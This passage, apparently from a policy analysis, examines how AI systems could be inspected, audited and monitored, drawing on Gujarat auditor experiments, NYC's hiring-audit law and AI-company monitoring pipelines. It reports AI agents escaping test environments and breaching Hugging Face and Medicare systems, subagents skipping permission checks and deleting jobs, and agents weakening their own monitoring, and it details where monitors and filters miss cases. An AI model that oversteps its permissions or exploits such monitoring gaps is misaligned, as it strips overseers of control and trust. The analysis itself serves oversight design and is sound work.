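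That estimate is probably too low, because many sites that lost the lottery one year were inspected later. By the end of the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the winners and 28% of the losers. Winning the lottery cut injuries by 3%, and dividing that by the 50-point gap gives a reduction of about 6% per inspection. Preventing even 0.8 injuries, at the study's value of about $54,000 each, would repay the $3,400 cost of an inspection 12 times over.

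### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The strongest evidence against inspecting at random comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the state's environmental regulator, which doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants but had to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants' compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly, and the researchers suspected poor targeting was the reason.

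Becker's condition allows for a result like this. If complying becomes cheaper for a firm than violating only when the chance of inspection reaches 27%, raising that chance from 5% to 10% won't lead the firm to comply.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of them got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten. Duflo and colleagues built a model of these choices and used the experiment to estimate parts of it. In their simulations, inspections the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

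The threefold gain is therefore a model estimate that depends on correct assumptions about how plants respond. The experiment showed only that extra random inspections did little. The regulator's choices still beat chance by a wide margin, even though it had poor information about how much each plant polluted. The researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

If the AI Office fills all its advertised posts, its enforcement staff will grow by a bit more than half. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that how the office chooses cases could matter more than the extra staff.

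### Where scores go wrong

A score built on firms' own reports can favor those that hide their problems. According to an article from the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank, targeting inspections by injury rate sends OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, to many firms that turn out to be fully compliant. The same method misses dangerous firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards haven't hurt anyone yet.

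The evidence on how much firms under-report is mixed. OSHA's checks on its survey found little misreporting, but other research that Johnson and colleagues review found that small employers were less likely to report injuries. Employers also recorded amputations more reliably than slow-developing conditions such as hearing loss. As a safeguard, OSHA put some workplaces on its target list because they had not answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates. An AI inspectorate could likewise target a provider that has millions of users but has never reported an incident.

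A risk score is also based only on data from places that inspectors have visited. Suppose 10% of employers in each of two regions break a rule, and inspectors have visited 100 employers in the first region and 10 in the second. They will find about ten violations in the first and one in the second. A model that counts violations will rate the first region ten times as risky, and inspectors who follow it will go back there. Using the violation rate helps, but there's a 35% chance that ten visits find no violations, which would make the second region look perfectly safe.

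Hampton wanted the scoring method published so that firms could see which improvements would lead to fewer visits. Hino and her colleagues warned that firms might instead manipulate the data they report, or relax their standards once they knew that inspectors were unlikely to come.

Who is right probably depends on what goes into the score. If it uses the results of earlier inspections, a firm can improve its score by complying, as in Harrington's scheme. A firm can't do much about its industry or location, so scoring those gives it no reason to behave better. Scoring a firm's own incident reports gives it a reason to report fewer incidents.

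Scores can also burden some groups unfairly. According to Conversable Economist, the US tax authority gives a lot of weight to how easily it can prove wrongdoing when it chooses whom to audit. It therefore audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because its computers can easily spot errors in those claims. Auditing ten people who each earn over $10 million might turn up nothing in nine cases and $500,000 in the tenth. Only 10% of those audits would succeed, but they would bring in an average of $50,000 each, far more than an audit of a low earner is likely to recover. By aiming for a high success rate, the authority puts more of the burden on poor people and collects less money.

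With pollution, the unfairness can come from too little inspection, because inspections protect the people who live nearby. An EPA program against severe water pollution at first left out about 40% of wastewater treatment facilities because of the type of permit they held, as Stanford News (2021) reported. *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* traced the exclusion to arbitrary differences between states' permit systems and found that it shifted protection away from areas with more minority residents. The bias came from the choice of facilities, so a more accurate model of the remaining ones would not have removed it. AI inspections mostly resemble pollution inspections. If an inspectorate's list leaves out the hiring tools that small employers use, people who apply to those employers lose the protection.

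### Why some inspections must stay random

Random inspections help with several of these problems. They reach sites that the scoring missed, and firms that know their score is low still run some risk of being caught. The inspectorate can also test the score fairly by comparing the violation rate at high-scoring sites with the rate at sites chosen at random. Hampton wanted a reason for every inspection but made an exception for a small random share.

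Making that share random reduces the benefit of inspections only modestly. Suppose targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as random ones, as in the Gujarat simulations. An inspectorate that makes a tenth of its inspections random then loses about 7% of the benefit of targeting them all. It probably loses less in practice, because the random inspections would replace those at the bottom of its priority list.

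How many random checks an overseer needs depends on how rare the failures are. If a share f of all cases fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n random checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula that Stigler used for repeated offences. Setting that chance to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number:

| Share of cases that fail | Checks needed to see at least one failure, with 95% confidence |
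| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For rare failures, the required sample size is about 3 ÷ f. It hardly depends on the total number of cases, so a company with a billion conversations needs about the same size sample as one with a million. A reviewer who reads 250 conversations a day could finish 2,995 in 12 working days.

The formula assumes that a check always recognizes a failure. If reviewers miss half of the failures, f must be halved, and finding a problem that occurs in 1% of cases takes 598 checks. The sample must also come from the whole population of interest. Reading 299 conversations from one bank's chatbot can reveal a fault in that chatbot but provides little evidence about chatbots at other banks. Even after 29 checks without a failure, the failure rate could still be almost 10%.

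Examining whole systems is slower. If each person examines ten systems a year, the rate invented for the earlier AI Office example, 299 systems would take 30 people a year.

Sampling could also work inside AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that staff no longer understand what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause work on it and delay any release that depends on it until they could.

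If one in ten of a lab's projects had no one who understood it, auditing 29 projects at random would probably reveal at least one such project. But Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose important work, which is a form of risk-based targeting. To estimate how common the problem is across the lab, auditors would have to choose some projects at random.

### What an AI risk score could use

In late 2026, European inspectorates have only some of what they would need for a score:

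| Input | What European inspectorates have in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Legal risk tier | The AI Act's categories, although the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027 |
| Incident reports | A duty on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but few reports yet on high-risk systems |
| Complaints | The AI Office's new complaint and whistleblower channels |
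| Scale of use | Published user numbers for very large platforms, but no count of ordinary deployments |
| Past inspections | Almost nothing, since active enforcement began in August |

The legal tiers are the easiest input to use, because they depend mainly on what a system is for. But they are crude, since a hiring tool at a company with ten employees can be in the same tier as one that screens a million applicants. The Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which will give authorities a list to draw from, but private deployers mostly don't have to register their use of a system. An authority may therefore know that a hiring tool exists without knowing which employers use it.

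Incident reports and complaints both depend on somebody noticing a problem. A customer can tell when a chatbot is rude, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her. An inspectorate that followed only complaints would probably hear too much about rude chatbots and too little about hiring software. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the state won't learn much about small deployments from those reports.

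Scale of use may be the most valuable of the missing inputs. OSHA would have averted more injuries by inspecting workplaces that had many of them, and an AI fault does more damage in a system that more people use. Platform user numbers are a poor substitute because they don't show how many people use a particular AI feature. Providers that run models on their own servers know much more, such as how many requests each business customer sends and how many of those requests trigger an alert. The AI Office can ask these providers for such figures.

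Even with those figures, an inspectorate couldn't yet copy the machine learning in the OSHA study. The study's predictive model was trained on years of injury records from workplaces that changed slowly, and the average site had about 27 serious injuries in five years. AI deployers may replace a model within months, and the worst outcomes people fear from AI may have no record to learn from. An inspectorate could instead track each firm's history, or pool the records of all deployments that use the same AI model.

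The Environment Agency's points system, described in Hampton's review, would be easier to copy than a trained model. The agency scored each site on the type of activity, its location, the pollution its permit allowed, and how well its operators managed it. Operators with good scores got fewer visits and paid lower charges. An AI version could start with points for legal tier, number of users, and the quality of the company's own monitoring, then adjust the points as inspection results came in.

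Inspecting a random share of systems would supply some of those results. If the AI Office's 71 enforcement staff could examine 710 systems a year, again at ten each, and chose a tenth of them at random, the Office would have 71 random results after one year. That would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a fault that affects a little over 4% of systems. For the same chance of finding a fault that affects 1%, it would need more than four years of results.

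## The case for paid auditors and self-reporting

An inspectorate could gather results much faster if other people did most of the examining. Supporters want firms to pay for outside audits and to report violations they find in their own systems. Inspectors would then concentrate on the auditors and on firms that report nothing.

Inspectors can oversee more deployments with the same number of repeat checks if they use them to test the auditors. Suppose 20 audit companies examine 10,000 deployments a year, and the inspectorate has time to repeat only 100 of those audits. Any one deployment has a 1% chance of a repeat, but the inspectorate can repeat five audits from each company. If a company falsifies 29% of its results, as pollution auditors in India once did, it has only an 18% chance of getting through five repeats undetected. A company that is caught could lose all 500 of its clients.

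### Lower penalties for firms that own up

A firm usually knows more about its own violations than an inspector does. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out what a government should charge a firm that admits one. They started from Becker's model and added a smaller penalty, r, for firms that report themselves before an inspector comes. In the notation used earlier, a firm that has broken a rule reports it if

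r ≤ p × d × F

because keeping quiet costs at least that much on average. (Their own model assumes that inspections always find violations, so d equals 1.)

The earlier firm faces a €15 million fine, a detection probability of one half, and inspections in 27% of years. Not reporting a violation costs it €2 million on average, so it will report if the penalty for a self-reported violation is €2 million or slightly less. Deterrence stays the same, since a firm deciding whether to violate still expects to pay about €2 million.

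Self-reporting saves the inspectorate the visits it would have made to firms that confess. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms violate. Without self-reporting, an inspection rate of 26.7% means 267 visits a year. With it, the 200 violators come forward, and inspecting the other 800 at the same rate takes 213 visits. The fraction of visits saved, one fifth, equals the share of firms that violate, so self-reporting saves very little where nearly every firm complies. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they replace the risk of a €15 million fine with a known payment.

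The scheme works only if inspectors can still find violations that firms don't disclose. If inspections stop, no firm will pay anything to confess. Kaplow and Shavell proved that with self-reporting, the best probability of inspection is always above zero, even where inspections are so expensive that a government without self-reporting would do best to make none.

Self-reporting also works poorly when inspections are very rare, because it makes existing deterrence cheaper without adding to it. At OSHA's average of one visit in 191 years, hiding a €15 million violation costs a firm an expected €39,000 or so a year, so the inspectorate can't charge more than that for a confession. A firm that saves €2 million by skipping safety checks could confess every year and still be far better off.

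The basic model also treats a violation as a single past act, but a firm that admits to skipping safety checks will probably have to start doing them. If inspectors come in only 10% of years, silence costs the firm €750,000 a year on average, while the checks cost €2 million. The firm will keep quiet even if the inspectorate waives the whole penalty for firms that report themselves.

### Licensed private regulators

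Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would hand much of the day-to-day work of regulation to private organizations. Gillian Hadfield is an academic, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee. Their scheme works like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as how often a bank's software approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as no unjustified disadvantage for protected groups in hiring.
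2. The government licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes, and audits them afterward.
3. Each firm in the field has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalize violations.

Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will lead private regulators to invent better tools. A regulator of banks, for example, might build software that regularly samples its clients' transactions and tests their AI systems. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public bodies would build such tools. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a license from each.

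Competition could equally reward leniency, since a firm that can choose its regulator may prefer one that is easy to satisfy. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argues that private regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because the government would hold them all to the outcomes it sets. They would presumably compete on price and convenience instead. This works if the government can measure the outcomes independently. It can count car crashes fairly easily, but it would have to test some hiring tools itself to learn whether a regulator's clients discriminate.

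### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep paid auditors honest comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where doubling inspections had little effect. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports the results to the plant and the state's regulator.

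On paper, the system was strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit company could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Auditors probably never took some of the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

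Working with the regulator, the researchers selected about half of 473 plants at random and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not where it would happen.
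4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups:

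| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent readings showed that 59% did. The new rules eliminated most false reports, though the second and third rows show that some auditors still reported suspiciously convenient numbers.

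In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit companies worked under both sets of rules at once. These companies reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or electricity, for plants far above the limit. It had imposed such a cutoff on about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme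 readings were genuine.

The extra inspections in the same years probably went to the wrong plants, while honest audits gave the regulator better information about every plant that filed one. An AI inspectorate with a fixed staff may therefore gain more from better auditors' reports than from extra visits.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't separate their effects. Accuracy pay probably helped on its own, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when that pay began. The researchers argue that the changes also depend on each other. Back-checks do little to deter an auditor who can still win clients by being lenient, and random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*,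 a page from J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong.

The reform did little to get more plants to file audits. About three in ten filed none in a given year, and the share was roughly the same in both groups. Plants that didn't file usually said the requirement didn't apply to them.

### New York City's missing audits

The same excuse has weakened New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote people has had to pay an independent auditor to test it every year for differences by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

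For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Even among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, only 14 had posted an audit. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports, covering 116 audits.

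These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Because the city keeps no central collection of audits, an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance."

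The published results look too good. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

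Kaplow and Shavell's condition explains why. Publishing a bad audit is a form of self-reporting, and it can lead to a discrimination lawsuit. Staying silent costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and only if the city notices. For an employer with a bad result, r was probably much larger than p × d × F.

The city did little to change that. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the first two years of enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. If all 17 were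 real, the city's detection probability was about 6%.

Some of these problems would be easy to fix. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

Gujarat's reforms would make New York's auditors more reliable, since employers in New York still choose and pay their auditors. But the reforms wouldn't affect employers that never order an audit. To reach those employers, the city would need to know who uses the tools. Most employers lease the tools from software vendors, so the vendors' customer lists would be a good start. However, the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere.

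### New duties for AI developers

American states have begun to impose reporting and audit duties on the largest AI developers. The dates below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026):

| Law | Duty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
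| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | 2028 (the rest of the law starts in 2027) |

A short deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that California's rule did not require a report. The rule covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behavior outside an evaluation, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers if the agent started in a test.

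The value of the Illinois audits will depend on how closely auditors look. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* to tell readers how far they can trust an audit. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a minimum for all the most capable systems. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the organization as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

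An audit may also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. New releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and software would monitor the fastest-changing parts between reviews.

To keep auditors independent, they recommend accreditation, disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a national "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since a 2002 reform. Evidence from Gujarat suggests such safeguards aren't enough. Auditors there already needed certificates and had to stop auditing a plant after three years, yet 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. In 2013 Duflo and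 colleagues knew of no reform in any field, including the American accounting reform, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and the Indian evidence is a reason to start with payment. Illinois could collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditors itself, at random. This will be less effective at first than it was in Gujarat, because few organizations have the skills to audit a leading AI company, and a developer can get to know them all if there are only three.

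### What auditors need to see

An honest auditor can still miss a violation if the company reveals too little. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

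Goyal and colleagues tested how much three resources help an auditor: access to a model's internal calculations, data (the number of queries the auditor can make), and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied all three resources across three tasks:

| Task | Main finding |
| --- | --- |
| Measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, and internal access by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
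| Detect when a developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another | An auditor that saw only final predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made |
| Detect lies by language models | With a little internal access, 100 conversations gave better results than 3,000 conversations without it |

For the lie-detection task, the researchers scored each auditor by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect auditor would score 1. An auditor with 3,000 conversations and no internal access averaged 0.90. An auditor with access to a single layer of the model's calculations averaged 0.92 with 100 conversations and reached 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper access added almost nothing for most of the models.

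Regulators could use these results to bargain with vendors. To protect its trade secrets, a vendor could keep a hiring tool's internals private and still allow a good discrimination audit, provided it permits enough queries. But an auditor who suspects the vendor of faking the answers needs access to the internals. The first two tasks used small artificial models with five inputs, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to commercial systems.

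The lie detectors also did poorly on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. Extra data often made them slightly worse on new kinds, perhaps because they had learned the details of one type of lie too well. An auditor who uses such a detector to certify that a model doesn't lie may have shown only that it doesn't tell the kind of lie the detector trained on.

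### Whistleblowers

Employees can expose violations that neither inspectors nor auditors would find. The AI Office's confidential channel, which McNeil described, is meant for them, and California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

Secrets are harder to keep in a large workforce because more people are likely to know them. Suppose 100 employees know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 63%. If only three people know, as might happen at a small deployer, the chance is 3%. Whistleblower channels should therefore work better for overseeing big AI providers than for the many small firms that use their models.

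They also make self-reporting more attractive. If every tip led to a €15 million fine, a provider with a 63% chance of exposure would do better to report itself if the penalty for a self-reported violation were below about €9.5 million. The real chance of exposure is probably lower, because colleagues who own shares in the company may all have the same reason to keep quiet, and those who took part in the violation may fear punishment themselves. Inspectors also have to investigate each tip before they can act on it.

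### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI’s Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

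The delay was at least two months, compared with California's limit of 15 days and New York's coming limit of 72 hours. But those deadlines might not have helped. Both laws require developers to report to an American state, not to a foreign government whose systems an agent has entered. A breach with minor direct effects probably also falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. And if a deadline runs from the day the company discovers an incident, slow detection gives the company more time to report.

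OpenAI also had little to gain from reporting the breach quickly. Its report brought public criticism and plans for tougher Australian rules. The government had apparently not noticed the breach on its own, so the chance of discovery without a report may have been small. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, a company in that position has a financial reason to say nothing.

Australia eventually got information that its own officials might never have found. But reported cases can't show how many incidents companies don't report. An inspectorate could estimate that number with back-checks like Gujarat's, by checking a random sample of a provider's activity logs for unreported incidents. These checks would also give the provider a stronger reason to report quickly.

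## The case for automated monitoring with human review of alerts

The activity logs of a large AI provider are far too long for people to read, but software can read all of them. Supporters of automated monitoring want software to check every session (one conversation with a chatbot or one task an agent carries out) and send people only those that look like violations. OSHA inspects about half a percent of workplaces a year, while a monitor that covers every session has an inspection probability of 100%. Keeping up with growing traffic takes more computing power but, at first sight, few extra staff.

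### China's automated air monitors

China's air pollution monitoring is a precedent. Local officials used to collect air readings and report them to the central government, which judged those officials partly on how clean their air was. In the early 2010s, the central government switched to automatic stations that sent it the readings directly.

Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after each city's switch to automatic monitors, which happened on different days in different cities. Reported levels of PM10 (fine airborne particles) jumped by 35% and stayed up. The air can't have become a third dirtier in city after city on the day the monitors changed. If the automatic readings were right, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution (1 − 1 ÷ 1.35 = 26%). The gap tended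 to be larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the low figures had probably led them to protect themselves too little.

Michael Greenstone also worked on the Gujarat experiments, in which auditors became more honest after the researchers changed who chose and paid them. China instead removed the people who had a motive to misreport the numbers. It could do so because a PM10 station measures a single quantity and the readings went to someone other than local officials. An AI monitor, by contrast, has to judge whether a chemistry question is homework or part of an attempt to make a weapon. It also usually belongs to the company whose systems it monitors, which decides how sensitive to make it.

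### From log to human decision

The process at AI companies has roughly five steps:

1. The company logs what users and agents write and what the agents do.
2. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads some or all of the log and flags suspicious passages.
3. A second program removes common kinds of false alarm, then summarizes and ranks the rest.
4. A person reads the cases at the top and decides which to dismiss and which to pass on.
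5. Staff investigate, undo the damage if they can, and change the model or its safeguards.

Anthropic has published figures for its own staff's use of AI agents. Those for February 2026 cover Claude Code, its coding agent, while those for April cover a wider monitoring system:

| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share screened | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | All written reasoning from the most common agent tools, a quarter of the steps in which those agents act, and 0.2% of other tool use |
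| Flags from the first monitor | About 10,000 a week | About 1% of monitored traffic |
| Filtering | A second model removes common false alarms | A second stage removes 95% of flags |
| Read by a person | About 20 transcripts a week, plus summaries | About 50 transcripts a week |

In February, a researcher read about one transcript for every 500 flags. Software decided most of the other cases or condensed them into a summary. Other leading companies seem to work on a similar scale. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which combines several companies' practices into one composite laboratory, puts human review at tens of cases a week. Where the delay is known, a case reaches a person about 30 minutes after the interaction ends.

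The share of traffic that the monitors cover is less clear. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that less than 0.1% of traffic is unmonitored, though this probably covers only coding agents. It also criticizes developers for not disclosing what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found in a trial assessment at Anthropic that the monitoring missed all traffic outside Claude Code. It also missed subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by 31 August it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models.

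A gap in coverage can completely hide an incident from monitoring. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent deleted them by mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Agents have also sometimes weakened their own monitoring.

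Traffic from outside the company can go unmonitored too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, about 50,000 people working for outside contractors used Anthropic's models with the filters against biological weapons switched off, generating around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording flags, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. Anthropic later ran one of its models over the stored transcripts. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse.

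Monitoring software can review far more transcripts than people can. Anthropic searched old transcripts for incidents like four it already knew about, in which its models had reached the open internet during security tests. It first scanned for signs such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, and then had Claude review those. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full time would have needed more than 400 years. Claude found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

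Both searches depended on stored transcripts, and users lose some privacy when transcripts are stored. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it caught several attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data may object. Even inside the company, a small minority of employees had opted out of monitoring by February, some because they handled user data.

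### Why most alerts are false

When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day, reviewers get 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours every day, or 10 to 11 eight-hour shifts.

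The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × a)

where b is the base rate (here 0.001%), d is the monitor's detection probability, and a is its false-alarm rate. A perfect d would add only one real alert a day. Reducing a makes a much bigger difference to the workload:

| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Working days of review, per day |
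| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,009 | 0.09% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 10.5 |
| 0.01% | 109 | 8% | 1.1 |
| 0.001% | 19 | 47% | 0.2 |

The result in the second row is far better than reading without a monitor, even though it looks bad. If the same 11 or so people read 1,009 sessions at random each day, they would come across a harmful one about every 100 days, whereas the monitor gives them nine harmful ones a day to review.

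With some monitors, a much larger share of alerts are real violations. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Its analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be real violations and 49% to be false. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had triggered them. The most common real violation was an exposed password or similar credential, which happens fairly often. If a monitor had the accuracy assumed in the example, 34% of its alerts would be real violations when about one session in 1,750 contained one, rather than one in 100,000. A monitor that works well for leaked passwords may therefore swamp its reviewers with false alerts when used to find much rarer violations.

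A second filter reduces false alarms but also removes some real cases. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts of staged misconduct into a day's traffic, its second stage forwarded four of them. Suppose the first monitor in the example flags 1% of harmless sessions, as Anthropic's does with ordinary traffic, and a second stage removes 95% of the false alarms and 20% of the real ones. Reviewers would then get about 507 alerts a day, 7 of them real. That halves their work compared with the original monitor, but they lose two real cases. Five transcripts are also far too few to estimate the true loss rate reliably. A filter that forwarded only 30% of real cases would still have a 3% chance of forwarding at least four out of five.

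The filter also seems to lose cases in practice. Anthropic's first monitor flagged two incidents in which a model had accidentally deleted many computing jobs, but neither reached a person through the pipeline. The company thinks the second stage was too focused on catastrophic risks. It regularly changes the filters without checking how many real cases the new versions remove.

Monitors have improved, though better detection can mean more alerts. Anthropic switched one monitor to a version that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. The new version caught 100% of made-up transcripts of dangerous behavior, up from 92%, but the share of ordinary traffic flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. Part of the increase in flags may reflect changes in how staff used the agents. If the monitor caused all of it, catching the last 8% of test cases required more than three times as many flags.

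### The detection probability of the whole chain

A violation has to get through every step before anyone acts on it. Take some round numbers. If the monitor covers half of the traffic and catches 90% of violations there, the second stage keeps 80%, and a reviewer recognizes 70% of the real cases, the chance of discovery is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 25%

The monitor's 90% is the number a company would most naturally advertise, and it is also the highest of the four.

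Repetition makes up for some of this. By Stigler's formula for repeated offences, if an agent commits ten similar violations, people have a 94% chance of discovering at least one. Anthropic relies on this kind of argument for its own agents, reasoning that an agent willing to do something harmful would probably do it more than once. If an agent has n opportunities and takes each with probability p, the chance of exactly one harmful act is highest when p = 1 ÷ n, and even then it is only about 37% when n is large. In the other 63% of cases, the agent either never acts or acts at least twice.

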